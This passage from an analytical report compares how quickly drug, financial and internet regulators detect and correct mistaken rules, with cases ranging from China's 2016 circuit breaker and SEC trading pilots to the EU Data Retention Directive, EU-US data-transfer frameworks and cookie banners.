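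It is harder to say whether the faster decisions were worse, partly because researchers have seldom studied the question. Ten of the 15 studies used the speed of approval as a main outcome, instead of the decision itself or its quality. The best-known attempt to connect deadlines with safety, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a boxed warning. This is consistent with the idea that reviewers facing a deadline approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer.

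Another possible explanation is that difficult applications tend to run up to the deadline and would have caused more trouble on any timetable. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the same journal. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs can change the result substantially. The finding is a reason to worry about hurried decisions at the deadline, but it is weaker evidence against fast review in general, since a well-staffed agency can be quick without rushing.

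### Useful drugs delayed or refused

Nearly all of this evidence concerns over-permissive errors. Over-restrictive ones, such as delaying or refusing a drug that works, hardly appear in the record.

When the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval, the company must run a trial that could prove the agency wrong, and officials track the trial's progress. But when the FDA rejects a drug, nobody has to check whether that decision was a mistake. The company can pay for another trial and apply again, or it can drop the drug.

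Even when another country decided differently, the approval dates alone may not show whether a refusal was a mistake. Europe approved trabectedin, one of the 89 cancer therapies in the transatlantic comparison, 2,958 days before the FDA did, a gap of more than eight years. The FDA had turned down an earlier application and approved the drug after a second one. If trabectedin was good enough all along, American patients lost eight years of access to it. But the second application may have contained better evidence, in which case the refusal was reasonable and Europe had taken a risk that turned out well.

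Delaying a drug can harm patients even if it is eventually approved. Of the 102 cancer indications that the FDA converted from accelerated to regular approval, 34 had confirmatory trials that showed longer survival. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that the accelerated route brought important drugs to market about three years earlier than the traditional one. An agency that insisted on full evidence first would have kept patients waiting for all 34, but it would have looked better if judged only on withdrawals, because it would have had fewer of them.

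Patients sometimes make this kind of error visible. One of the studies in Forrest and colleagues' review found that the FDA moved faster on diseases with wealthy advocacy groups and plenty of media coverage, most notably AIDS. People with AIDS knew which drugs were in trials and that they might not live to see them approved. Accelerated approval grew out of that crisis, so it can be seen as correcting an over-restrictive rule. Most patients are in a weaker position, particularly those who will only fall ill after the refusal.

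Fear of making an error that can't be found later has also influenced regulators' decisions. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although its advisory committee had voted against it. Forrest and colleagues report that the official who overruled the agency's scientific reviewers cited concern that a rejection might threaten the manufacturer's financial survival. That reasoning could excuse almost any weak application from a small company. But if a refusal bankrupts the only firm developing a drug, nobody may be left to run the trial that would show the refusal was wrong.

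## How quickly do financial regulators reverse their mistakes?

Financial regulation is a closer comparison for AI law than drug approval is, because many of its mistakes lie in general rules. The evidence on trading rules is also unusually good, since exchanges record every trade and a rule's effects can show within minutes. Faults in lending or auditing rules take much longer to appear.

### Four trading days in China

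In the summer of 2015, the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% in three months. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading across the whole market after a large price move. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The CSRC wanted to give frightened investors time to calm down.

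Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, trace the introduction and withdrawal of China's circuit breaker. The CSRC consulted the public for two weeks in September 2015, announced the final version on 4 December and brought it into force on 1 January 2016. Investors thought the planned 30-minute halt was too long, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2015), so the exchanges cut it to 15 minutes after the consultation. Others had doubted that China needed the breaker, since single stocks already had daily price limits.

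On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% and the market closed. An analyst at the bank UBS, whose note cnyes (2016) published, pointed out that the index had been down about 4% for most of the morning. He thought the halt had made investors worry about being unable to sell, so they sold faster.

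The CSRC disagreed at first. In a statement of 5 January, reprinted in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), its spokesman said the breaker had helped somewhat to calm the market and that investors needed time to adjust. Two days later the breaker tripped again. *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), from HKEX, the operator of Hong Kong's stock exchange, gives the first halt as 9:42 to 9:57 a.m., and a second HKEX notice gives the market's close for the day as 9:58. That evening the CSRC decided to suspend the mechanism. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the same spokesman: "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect." The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2016) suspended the rule from 8 January.

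Counting from the announcement on 4 December, detecting the mistake took 31 days, deciding to reverse it took 3, and unwinding it took 1. Most of the detection time was spent waiting for the rule to take effect.

Economists call the problem the magnet effect. Suppose an investor plans to sell some shares this week and is in no hurry. If the index is down 4.5% and a halt begins at 5%, waiting has become risky, because the investor may soon be unable to sell at any price. So the investor sells now. Others reason the same way, and their selling pushes the index to the threshold. The effect was probably worse in China because the thresholds were only two points apart. Once the first halt ended, everyone knew that another small fall would close the market for the day. (The American thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%.)

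Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second data on index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely and investors wanted to trade more, but the supply of willing counterparties did not grow. They found no such pattern in an earlier period, when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt but no breaker existed. They did not find that ordinary volatility rose near the threshold. By contrast, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, predict from a model that it should rise sharply and report data that support the model. Li, Hou and Zhang (2021), in *The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market*, also found a downward magnet effect, both for single stocks and for the index. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences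 of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts made the market slower to find the right prices and added to volatility.

This doesn't show that the breaker was the main cause of the slump. The CSRC denied that it was, and *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, mentions another worry, the approaching end of a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders. Shanghai's main index fell by more than a fifth in January, and the circuit breaker was not in force for most of the month. The rule was still a mistake, because it was meant to calm the market and failed to.

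The CSRC corrected its mistake very quickly, but it could have found it before anyone traded under the rule. An afternoon spent checking old price data might have been enough. Science and Technology Daily cites a count by the investment bank CICC that the CSI 300 had moved more than 5% within a day 105 times in 11 years, and more than 7% 33 times. A rule meant for emergencies would therefore have taken effect nearly ten times in an average year. BOFIT notes that the breaker would have halted trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

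### The ban on short selling

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. On 18 September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an emergency order banning most short sales of 797 financial stocks. It feared that short sellers were driving down the share prices of other financial firms. The exchanges soon extended the list to nearly 1,000 stocks. The order expired on 8 October.

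The short-selling ban's effect on prices is hard to judge because the government announced its plan to buy banks' bad assets just as the ban began, and either could have raised bank shares. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) compared banned stocks with similar stocks outside the ban, and also looked at stocks added to the list later, when there was no rescue announcement. Short selling of large banned stocks fell by about 77%, but the paper found no sign that the ban had supported prices. The ban did damage liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price. For all but the smallest quarter of the banned firms, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, and prices swung more within the day. Short sellers are often willing to sell when someone wants to buy, so removing them makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

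*Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) estimated the effects of the bans by comparing countries that restricted short-selling of different stocks on different dates. It found that the bans reduced liquidity and made prices slower to reflect bad news. They did not hold prices up, except possibly for American financial stocks, where the ban's effect is hard to separate from that of the rescue plan.

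Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told Reuters at the end of 2008 that the costs of the ban on short selling appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the commission would not do it again. He said this twelve weeks after the ban had ended, so his admission can't have caused it to end. The ban's short duration limited the damage, whether or not anyone had yet learned that it was a mistake. Strictly speaking, the ban's end doesn't count as a correction, because nobody chose to undo it, and the lesson could help only in the next crisis. Several European governments banned short selling again in 2011 and 2020, so some regulators either missed the lesson or weighed the evidence differently.

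### Trying a rule on some stocks first

The SEC has twice applied a trading rule to some stocks and not to others, which created the comparison group that a national rule usually lacks.

Its first experiment tested the uptick rule, which dated from 1938. The rule generally allowed short sales only at a price above the last different price, to stop short sellers from pushing a falling stock down further. By the 2000s many people doubted that it did any good. The SEC had proposed suspending the rule in 1976 to study what happened, but dropped the idea in 1980.

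In 2004 the SEC adopted Regulation SHO, a set of short-selling rules that let it run a pilot. Staff ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies, by trading volume within each market and chose every third one. From 2 May 2005 the SEC lifted price restrictions on short sales of these roughly 1,000 stocks and kept them for the others. The selection was not strictly random, but it made the two groups very similar, and neither companies nor officials could choose which stocks were included.

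The SEC's economists reported in February 2007 that the price restrictions on short selling had little benefit. *It's SHO Time!* (Diether, Lee and Werner, 2009) found that short selling increased in the pilot stocks, but their daily returns and volatility did not differ from the control group's. Trading costs and volatility within the day rose slightly for pilot stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC's rule was 69 years old when the agency voted to abolish the price restrictions in June 2007, about four months after the economists' report. The restrictions ended about three weeks later, in early July.

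After the financial crisis hit, many investors and members of Congress blamed the repeal for the collapse in bank shares, and in February 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 for a narrower version of the old rule. It applies only after a stock has fallen at least 10% in a day, and lasts for the rest of that day and the next. The pilot had run in a fairly calm market, so it provided little evidence about what short sellers do in a panic, which is a fair reason to doubt the repeal. But the SEC had no comparable experiment showing that the repeal had done harm, and the two dissenting commissioners objected to the lack of evidence. Since the new rule may have been either a sensible precaution or mainly a response to public anger, it is safer to count it as a reversal than as a correction.

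The second experiment concerned the tick size, the smallest step by which a quoted price can change. American exchanges had moved from fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001. Some people in the industry thought this had hurt small companies, because dealers earned less from trading their shares and so had less reason to support them with research. In the Tick Size Pilot, which began in October 2016, the SEC had exchanges widen the tick from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller companies, with about 1,200 others as controls. It split the treated stocks into three groups:

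| Group | Quotes | Trades | Extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 cent | 1 cent | None |
| First test group | 5 cents | 1 cent | None |
| Second test group | 5 cents | 5 cents, with exceptions | None |
| Third test group | 5 cents | 5 cents, with exceptions | Venues must generally display a quote at the best price before matching trades there |

The pilot's design let researchers separate the effect of wider quotes from the effects of the other restrictions. Rindi and Werner (2019), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, while more shares were on offer at the best price. This hurt people making small trades, who pay the gap and don't need the extra shares. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2020), in *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks*, found that the wider tick lowered share prices by 1.75% to 3.2% for treated companies whose gap had previously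 been small, even though the pilot was supposed to help them.

The SEC let the pilot end in September 2018 and did not extend the wider tick to other companies. In 2024 it moved in the opposite direction, adopting a rule that allows half-cent quotes for many heavily traded stocks. If the SEC had imposed the five-cent tick on every small company in 2016, it would have had no control group, and the lower share prices would have been much easier to attribute to other causes.

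The pilot couldn't test whether wider ticks would eventually lead more small companies to go public, as supporters hoped. It lasted two years and covered companies that were already listed, and a founder deciding whether to list cares about the rules ten years from now.

Experiments also have drawbacks. The tick-size mistake cost investors in 1,200 companies money for two years. And when researchers repeatedly reuse the same experiment to test new ideas, some will find effects by chance. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg, Samadi and Werner, 2023) showed that many published results from the short-selling pilot may be false positives for this reason. The basic findings on trading are more reliable, because the SEC designed the pilot to measure them.

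### Slower corrections

Rules outside the trading day have taken much longer to fix:

| Rule | Detection | Decision | Unwinding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's circuit breaker | 31 days | 3 days | 1 day | 35 days |
| US audit standard for internal controls | 13 months | 25 months | 6 months | 3 years 8 months |
| UK mortgage affordability test | 7 years 6 months | 6 months | 6 weeks | 8 years 1 month |

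In response to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress in 2002 required auditors of public companies to check each company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, wrote the detailed instructions in Auditing Standard No. 2, which it adopted on 9 March 2004.

Auditors applied the standard in a way that was expensive for companies. A survey of 217 large companies by Financial Executives International, a trade association, found that complying with the new requirements cost an average of $4.36 million in the first year. The SEC heard the complaints at a public meeting in April 2005, which the table treats as the end of the first interval. Regulators first tried to fix the problem without changing the standard, by telling auditors in May 2005 to use more judgment and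 concentrate on the riskiest areas. This didn't work well enough, and the board proposed a new standard in December 2006 and adopted it on 24 May 2007. Under Auditing Standard No. 5, auditors had to start from the risks to the accounts as a whole, and no longer had to evaluate management's own review process. The new standard became compulsory for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007.

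In a 2009 study, SEC staff found that the average cost of complying had fallen by about 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of that saving would have come anyway, as companies and auditors got used to the work. But in 2012 the board reported that its inspectors had examined 309 of these audits in 2010, and that in 46 of them (15%) the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion on internal controls. There is no comparable figure for the old standard, so this doesn't prove that the correction went too far, but it does show why lower costs aren't enough to judge whether the correction worked.

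The mortgage test took even longer to reverse, and it isn't clear that it was a mistake. In June 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the financial system, wanted to stop households from taking on dangerous amounts of debt. It limited the share of new mortgages that could be 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. It also told lenders to check that borrowers could still pay if interest rates rose by three percentage points.

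The committee reviewed these measures in 2019 and kept them. In December 2021 it concluded that the income limit probably provided most of the protection when house prices rose quickly, and that the limit and the conduct regulator's own affordability rules would be enough without the separate test. It consulted from February to May 2022, announced the decision on 20 June and withdrew the test on 1 August.

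The first clock was long here partly because of the kind of harm the test was meant to prevent. A test against high interest rates looks useless while rates stay low. The test's drawbacks were also hard to see, because a family that couldn't borrow enough for a house just didn't buy it. Then rates rose as the committee was removing the test. The Bank's main rate went from 0.1% in early December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, a much larger increase than the one used in the test. Mortgage arrears grew but stayed well below their level after the 2008 crisis. Perhaps the test had kept out borrowers who would have defaulted, or perhaps low unemployment and the other rules would have been enough without it. The committee had expected the remaining rules to be enough, and the evidence so far is consistent with that.

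### When undoing a rule may be the mistake

After the 2008 crisis, Congress made American banks with at least $50 billion in assets follow stricter standards, including on capital, liquid assets and stress tests, in which a bank shows how it would survive a recession. Critics, including some who supported the law's aims, thought the threshold was too low. In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, suggested raising the threshold to $100 billion. So there was a decent case that the original rule was too restrictive.

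In May 2018 Congress went further and raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. The Federal Reserve wrote lighter rules for most of these banks in October 2019.

Silicon Valley Bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from the bank, which had about $209 billion in assets. They were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic failed on 1 May.

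Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that the looser rules and less assertive supervision had made its problems harder to catch. He estimated that under the rules before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would also have faced stress tests earlier.

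Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the old rules were aimed at other dangers. Silicon Valley Bank lost money on government-backed bonds, which the liquidity rule treated as safe. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling, so a test would probably have missed the risk. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, also disputed the estimates, calculating that the bank would have met the full liquidity requirement. Supervisors had noticed many of the problems anyway. When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings from them, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's enhanced standards for holding companies had never applied to Signature or First Republic, because neither bank had one.

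The defenders are probably right that the old rules would not have stopped the run, since even a bank with 17% more liquid assets could not easily have paid out $142 billion in two days. But Barr's argument doesn't depend on that, because a shortfall in December would have forced the managers to act three months before the run, when they could still have raised money quietly. The loosening looks like one cause among several, and how much it mattered depends largely on whether supervisors would have used the extra information better than they used the 31 warnings.

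Congress took eight years to change a threshold that even some supporters thought too low, and the bank failures came nearly five years after the change. Regulators have struggled to correct that change. In July 2023 they proposed stricter capital rules for banks above $100 billion, but the industry fought the plan, and in September 2024 Barr announced that they would rewrite it. A fast repeal would have scored well on correction time in 2018, but it might have caused more damage.

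### Fifteen years of model-risk guidance

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and spot fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on testing and controlling these models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026.

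Banks tend to treat guidance as if it were law because their examiners have read it. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes heavy spending on documentation and regular model checks. It also notes complaints that examiners and banks had applied the model risk guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In October 2025 the OCC (2025) told small banks that it would not criticise them solely for how often they checked their models, if their choice was reasonable. This was the first formal step towards correction, fourteen and a half years after the guidance appeared. Replacement guidance followed six months later and took effect at once.

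The true detection time was presumably shorter, since bankers usually complain well before fourteen years have passed. The size of the mistake is also unclear. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in technology, but doesn't estimate what the old guidance cost or the losses it prevented. Complaints from supervised firms are useful evidence of the costs, but they are a poor guide to the benefits.

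The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is shorter and looser than the version it replaces. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a footnote. Banks are to rely on their general risk controls for these systems, and the agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

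Waiting had some merit, because guidance written in April 2026 about AI agents could have been out of date by Christmas, and the 2011 text shows how long outdated guidance can last. But banks were already using the technology. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about it in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks.

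The usual checks are also hard to apply to agents. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) points out that reviewing a model requires a fixed version, a test result and somebody's approval, and an agent that keeps rewriting itself has none of these. He simulated a credit-screening agent that could change only its instructions and tools, and each change had to pass a test before taking effect. The test let through 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of those 144 increased errors on past cases held back for checking. A weaker check, based only on recent visible errors, let through 309 harmful changes. The data were synthetic and the simulation used no language model, so the setup was very different from a working bank. Still, the results suggest that regulators could have adapted some of the usual checks to agents instead of leaving agents out.

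The OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, 201 days after the exclusion. The name follows an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as a term for AI. The full framework (OCC, 2026) gives examiners sixteen areas to consider and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central idea is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can send payments may need more supervision than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which should make it easier to correct than guidance that stood for fifteen years.

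However, only one of the three agencies issued the framework, and it wrote it for examiners. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. National banks still have no specific standard that an AI agent must meet, although their examiners now have a list of things to ask about one.

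## How quickly are mistakes in internet law corrected?

People mostly agree on what a drug or a trading rule is for, and researchers can often measure whether it works. Both are harder with internet law. A law that makes phone companies store everybody's call records may help the police but reduce privacy, and no experiment can settle how much privacy people should give up for more convictions. Legislators therefore seldom agree that an internet law was a mistake, and courts do much of the correcting. A court can overrule the body that wrote the law, which helps when that body doesn't want to admit an error. But judges decide whether a law complies with a higher one, such as a constitution, not whether it has good results.

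### Two laws struck down in court

President Bill Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996, according to Media Coalition, an American free-speech group. The act made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. Senator Patrick Leahy had voted against the law because he thought it was too broad, according to MTSU's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

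The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the day the law was signed. A federal judge blocked part of it a week later, and a three-judge panel blocked both provisions that June. In *Supreme Court Decision Striking Down the CDA* (1997), Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that protecting children was a legitimate goal, but found that the law suppressed much speech that adults had a right to exchange. Most non-commercial websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, and parents would soon be able to buy reasonably effective filtering software. Congress had added the provisions without holding hearings on the problems they would raise.

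The EU's Data Retention Directive lasted much longer. It required phone and internet companies to store, for six months to two years, records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The European Commission proposed it in September 2005, two months after the London bombings, and the EU adopted it less than six months later. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) declared it invalid in 2014 because storing nearly everyone's records was out of proportion to the aim of fighting serious crime.

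| | Indecency provisions | Data Retention Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | 8 February 1996 | 15 March 2006 |
| Successful challenge filed | 8 February 1996 | 11 August 2006 |
| Enforcement first blocked | 15 February 1996 (in part) | Never across the EU |
| Struck down | 26 June 1997 | 8 April 2014 |
| Total | 1 year 4 months | 8 years 1 month |

Campaigners went to court within months in both cases, so the difference in speed arose after that. Congress had written a fast route into the American law, under which challenges went to a special three-judge court and then straight to the Supreme Court. In the EU, citizens and campaign groups can rarely challenge a directive directly. They have to sue in a national court and persuade the judge to refer the question to the CJEU.

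Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, took that route. According to the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) and a footnote in the Commission's evaluation, the Irish High Court agreed to refer the case in May 2010, almost four years after the group had sued. It made the formal reference in January 2012, and the CJEU received it that June and decided the case 22 months later. More than six of the eight years had passed before the case reached the court that could end the directive.

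The Irish government had also challenged the directive, but only on the ground that the EU had used the wrong legal power to pass it. The CJEU rejected that argument in 2009 without considering privacy. EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland* describes how the two cases overlapped. Courts generally rule only on the arguments put to them, so a law can survive one challenge and later be struck down for a mistake that nobody raised in the first case.

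Slow procedure explains only part of the delay. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the 2014 judgment rests, became binding only in December 2009. If the Irish case had reached Luxembourg in 2007, the campaigners might well have lost. The Americans had the First Amendment, which was two centuries old and required the government to justify restricting speech.

### What the Commission did in the meantime

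A review clause required the Commission to evaluate the directive by September 2010. By then constitutional courts in Romania and Germany had annulled their countries' versions of the law, and the Czech court followed in March 2011. If the Romanian ruling of October 2009 counts as the first credible evidence of error, detection took about three and a half years and the decision took another four and a half.

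The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) came out in April, seven months late. The Commission called data retention "a valuable tool" but admitted that the supporting evidence was limited in some respects. Some of the figures supported shorter storage periods. In the nine countries that supplied a breakdown, 86% of the records the authorities requested in 2008 were less than six months old, and only 2% were more than a year old. The Commission said it would consider shortening the periods and promised to propose amendments, but the EU had not amended the directive when the court struck it down three years later.

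The Commission also kept enforcing the law. Sweden's parliament had delayed passing its version, partly because members disagreed about privacy. The CJEU's *Sweden is ordered to make a lump sum payment* (2013) reports that the court rejected this excuse and ordered Sweden to pay €3 million. Ten months later, the same court declared the directive invalid. A legal system needs governments to obey laws that nobody has yet struck down, but punishing Sweden removed a source of evidence, since a country without the law could have served as a comparison.

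### After the judgment

SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014) reported that the ruling applied from the day the directive had come into force, so the correction was formally immediate. Correcting the national laws has taken longer. Belgium has lost two retention laws, after CJEU judgments in 2014 and 2020, and is now defending a third. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, complain that France and Denmark have made permanent use of an exception the court created in 2020 for serious threats to national security. Both work for digital-rights groups, but the French practice is well documented. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, cite research finding that French authorities have continuously declared such a threat since 1994.

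The court may loosen its own rule. On 3 September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of its advocates general, proposed allowing companies to store everyone's records if they keep different kinds of data strictly apart, so that nobody can piece together a person's private life. His opinion does not bind the judges, and he still found the Belgian law in breach (CJEU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Commission has been considering a new EU law. It had planned to finish the impact assessment by March 2026, but the European Parliament's research service had seen no published results by July (EPRS, 2026).

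The evidence on whether the directive worked is thin. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a 2026 study of 11 member states, the first academic study of its kind, which found that crime fell after countries introduced retention. The fall began at least a year later and seemed to come from deterrence, with little sign that the police were catching more criminals. Countries that adopt such laws may also be changing their policing in other ways, so one study can't establish that retention reduced crime. Even if it did, the judgment could still be correct, because a law can reduce crime and still intrude too much on privacy.

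The American ruling also looks less final now. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998, the Child Online Protection Act, and courts blocked it before anyone could enforce it, although the litigation lasted until 2009. Then, in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes many pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The Court distinguished the 1997 case, partly because the earlier law was much broader and partly because the technology had changed. Age checks that were impractical for most websites in 1997 may be reasonable now, so the new ruling doesn't show that striking down the indecency provisions was a mistake. But when a court judges a law on the technology of the time, it will sometimes need to reconsider the question later.

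### Three agreements on data transfers

A company in the EU may generally send personal data to another country only if the data will be properly protected there. The Commission can declare that a country's protection is adequate, which spares companies from arranging safeguards of their own. It has done this for American companies that sign up to certain privacy rules three times:

| Framework | Adopted | Struck down | Lasted |
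|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 26 July 2000 | 6 October 2015 | 15 years 2 months |
| Privacy Shield | 12 July 2016 | 16 July 2020 | 4 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | 10 July 2023 | In force in November 2026 | More than 3 years |

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence services were collecting from internet companies. The same month, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The Commission published 13 recommendations for improving Safe Harbor that November but left it in force, and the CJEU struck it down in 2015. The judges objected that Europeans had no legal remedy and that the Commission had never established that American law kept surveillance within proper limits.

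Privacy Shield came with written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson at the US State Department to handle complaints. The CJEU found both inadequate in 2020, because American law still allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give binding orders to the intelligence services. By the court's standard, the Commission had repeated its mistake nine months after the judges struck down Safe Harbor. It seems more accurate to count this as one error that lasted almost 20 years, with a nine-month gap, than as two errors that lasted 15 years and 4 years.

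The current framework made larger changes. President Joe Biden signed an order in October 2022 that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and the US set up a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the intelligence services. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, argued that these changes were not enough. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, rejected his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe has appealed.

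The General Court assessed American law as it stood in 2023, and the law has changed since. Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data* quotes the judges' reminder that the Commission may suspend, amend or repeal its decision if the law changes. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause, according to PPC Land's *Supreme Court FTC ruling sinks EU-US data deal, noyb says* (2026). The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew EU-US data transfers*, Schrems's campaign group noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on an independent FTC, and calls for an orderly withdrawal. A month after the ruling, the EU's data protection regulators wrote to the Commission about it and asked for a review of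 the framework.

EU and US officials think the framework is safe. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports the case they made at a conference that November. They said that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that most complaints should be resolved before they reach it. This responds to the worry that the FTC won't act, but not to the objection that a president could now stop it from acting.

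The Commission must monitor American law, so in principle it could correct the decision without waiting for a judge. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) considers a repeal unlikely. The Commission negotiated the framework, and more than 3,700 organisations now take part in it. Both earlier frameworks ended because Schrems challenged them in court, and he said in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge.

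The Commission's approach has a reasonable defence. Without a framework, most companies would keep sending data under standard contracts, which can't stop American surveillance either. Each new version also improved on the last. Accepting a flawed agreement that a court forces both sides to improve every few years may protect people better than holding out for a perfect one, although it gives the Commission little reason to get the agreement right the first time.

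### Cookie banners

Since November 2009, the EU's e-Privacy Directive has required websites to get a person's consent before storing or reading information on their device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. The rule covers cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices. Legislators wanted people to decide for themselves whether companies could track them. In practice, people get a banner on almost every site, and many click whatever makes it go away.

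The Commission acknowledged the problem on 10 January 2017. It found in its evaluation that the consent rule had failed to achieve its aims, because people were accepting tracking cookies without understanding them. The rule also covered harmless uses, such as counting visitors, but didn't clearly cover some newer tracking methods. Detection therefore took at most a little over seven years, and probably less, because users had been complaining long before then.

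Researchers have since shown that clicks on cookie banners reveal little about what people want. In 2019 Christine Utz and colleagues tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Small changes in position and wording altered people's choices considerably, and the team estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow every kind of cookie if they had to opt in to each. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That experiment had only 40 participants, but website owners evidently expected a similar effect. Of 680 British sites the team checked, only 11.8% met the minimum legal requirements they tested for.

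The total time Europeans spend on cookie banners is much less certain. Legiscope, a company that sells privacy-compliance software, estimated in 2024 that it was 575 million hours a year, assuming that each user sees 1,020 banners a year and spends five seconds on each. If users spent an average of one second instead, the estimate would fall by 80%, so it is best read as a guess that the total is large.

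On the day it admitted the failure, the Commission proposed a new e-Privacy Regulation that would have let people set their preferences once, in the browser. Publishers and advertisers feared losing income, privacy groups wanted stronger protection, and governments wanted room for data retention. The Commission could not change the law without the Parliament and the governments, which never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

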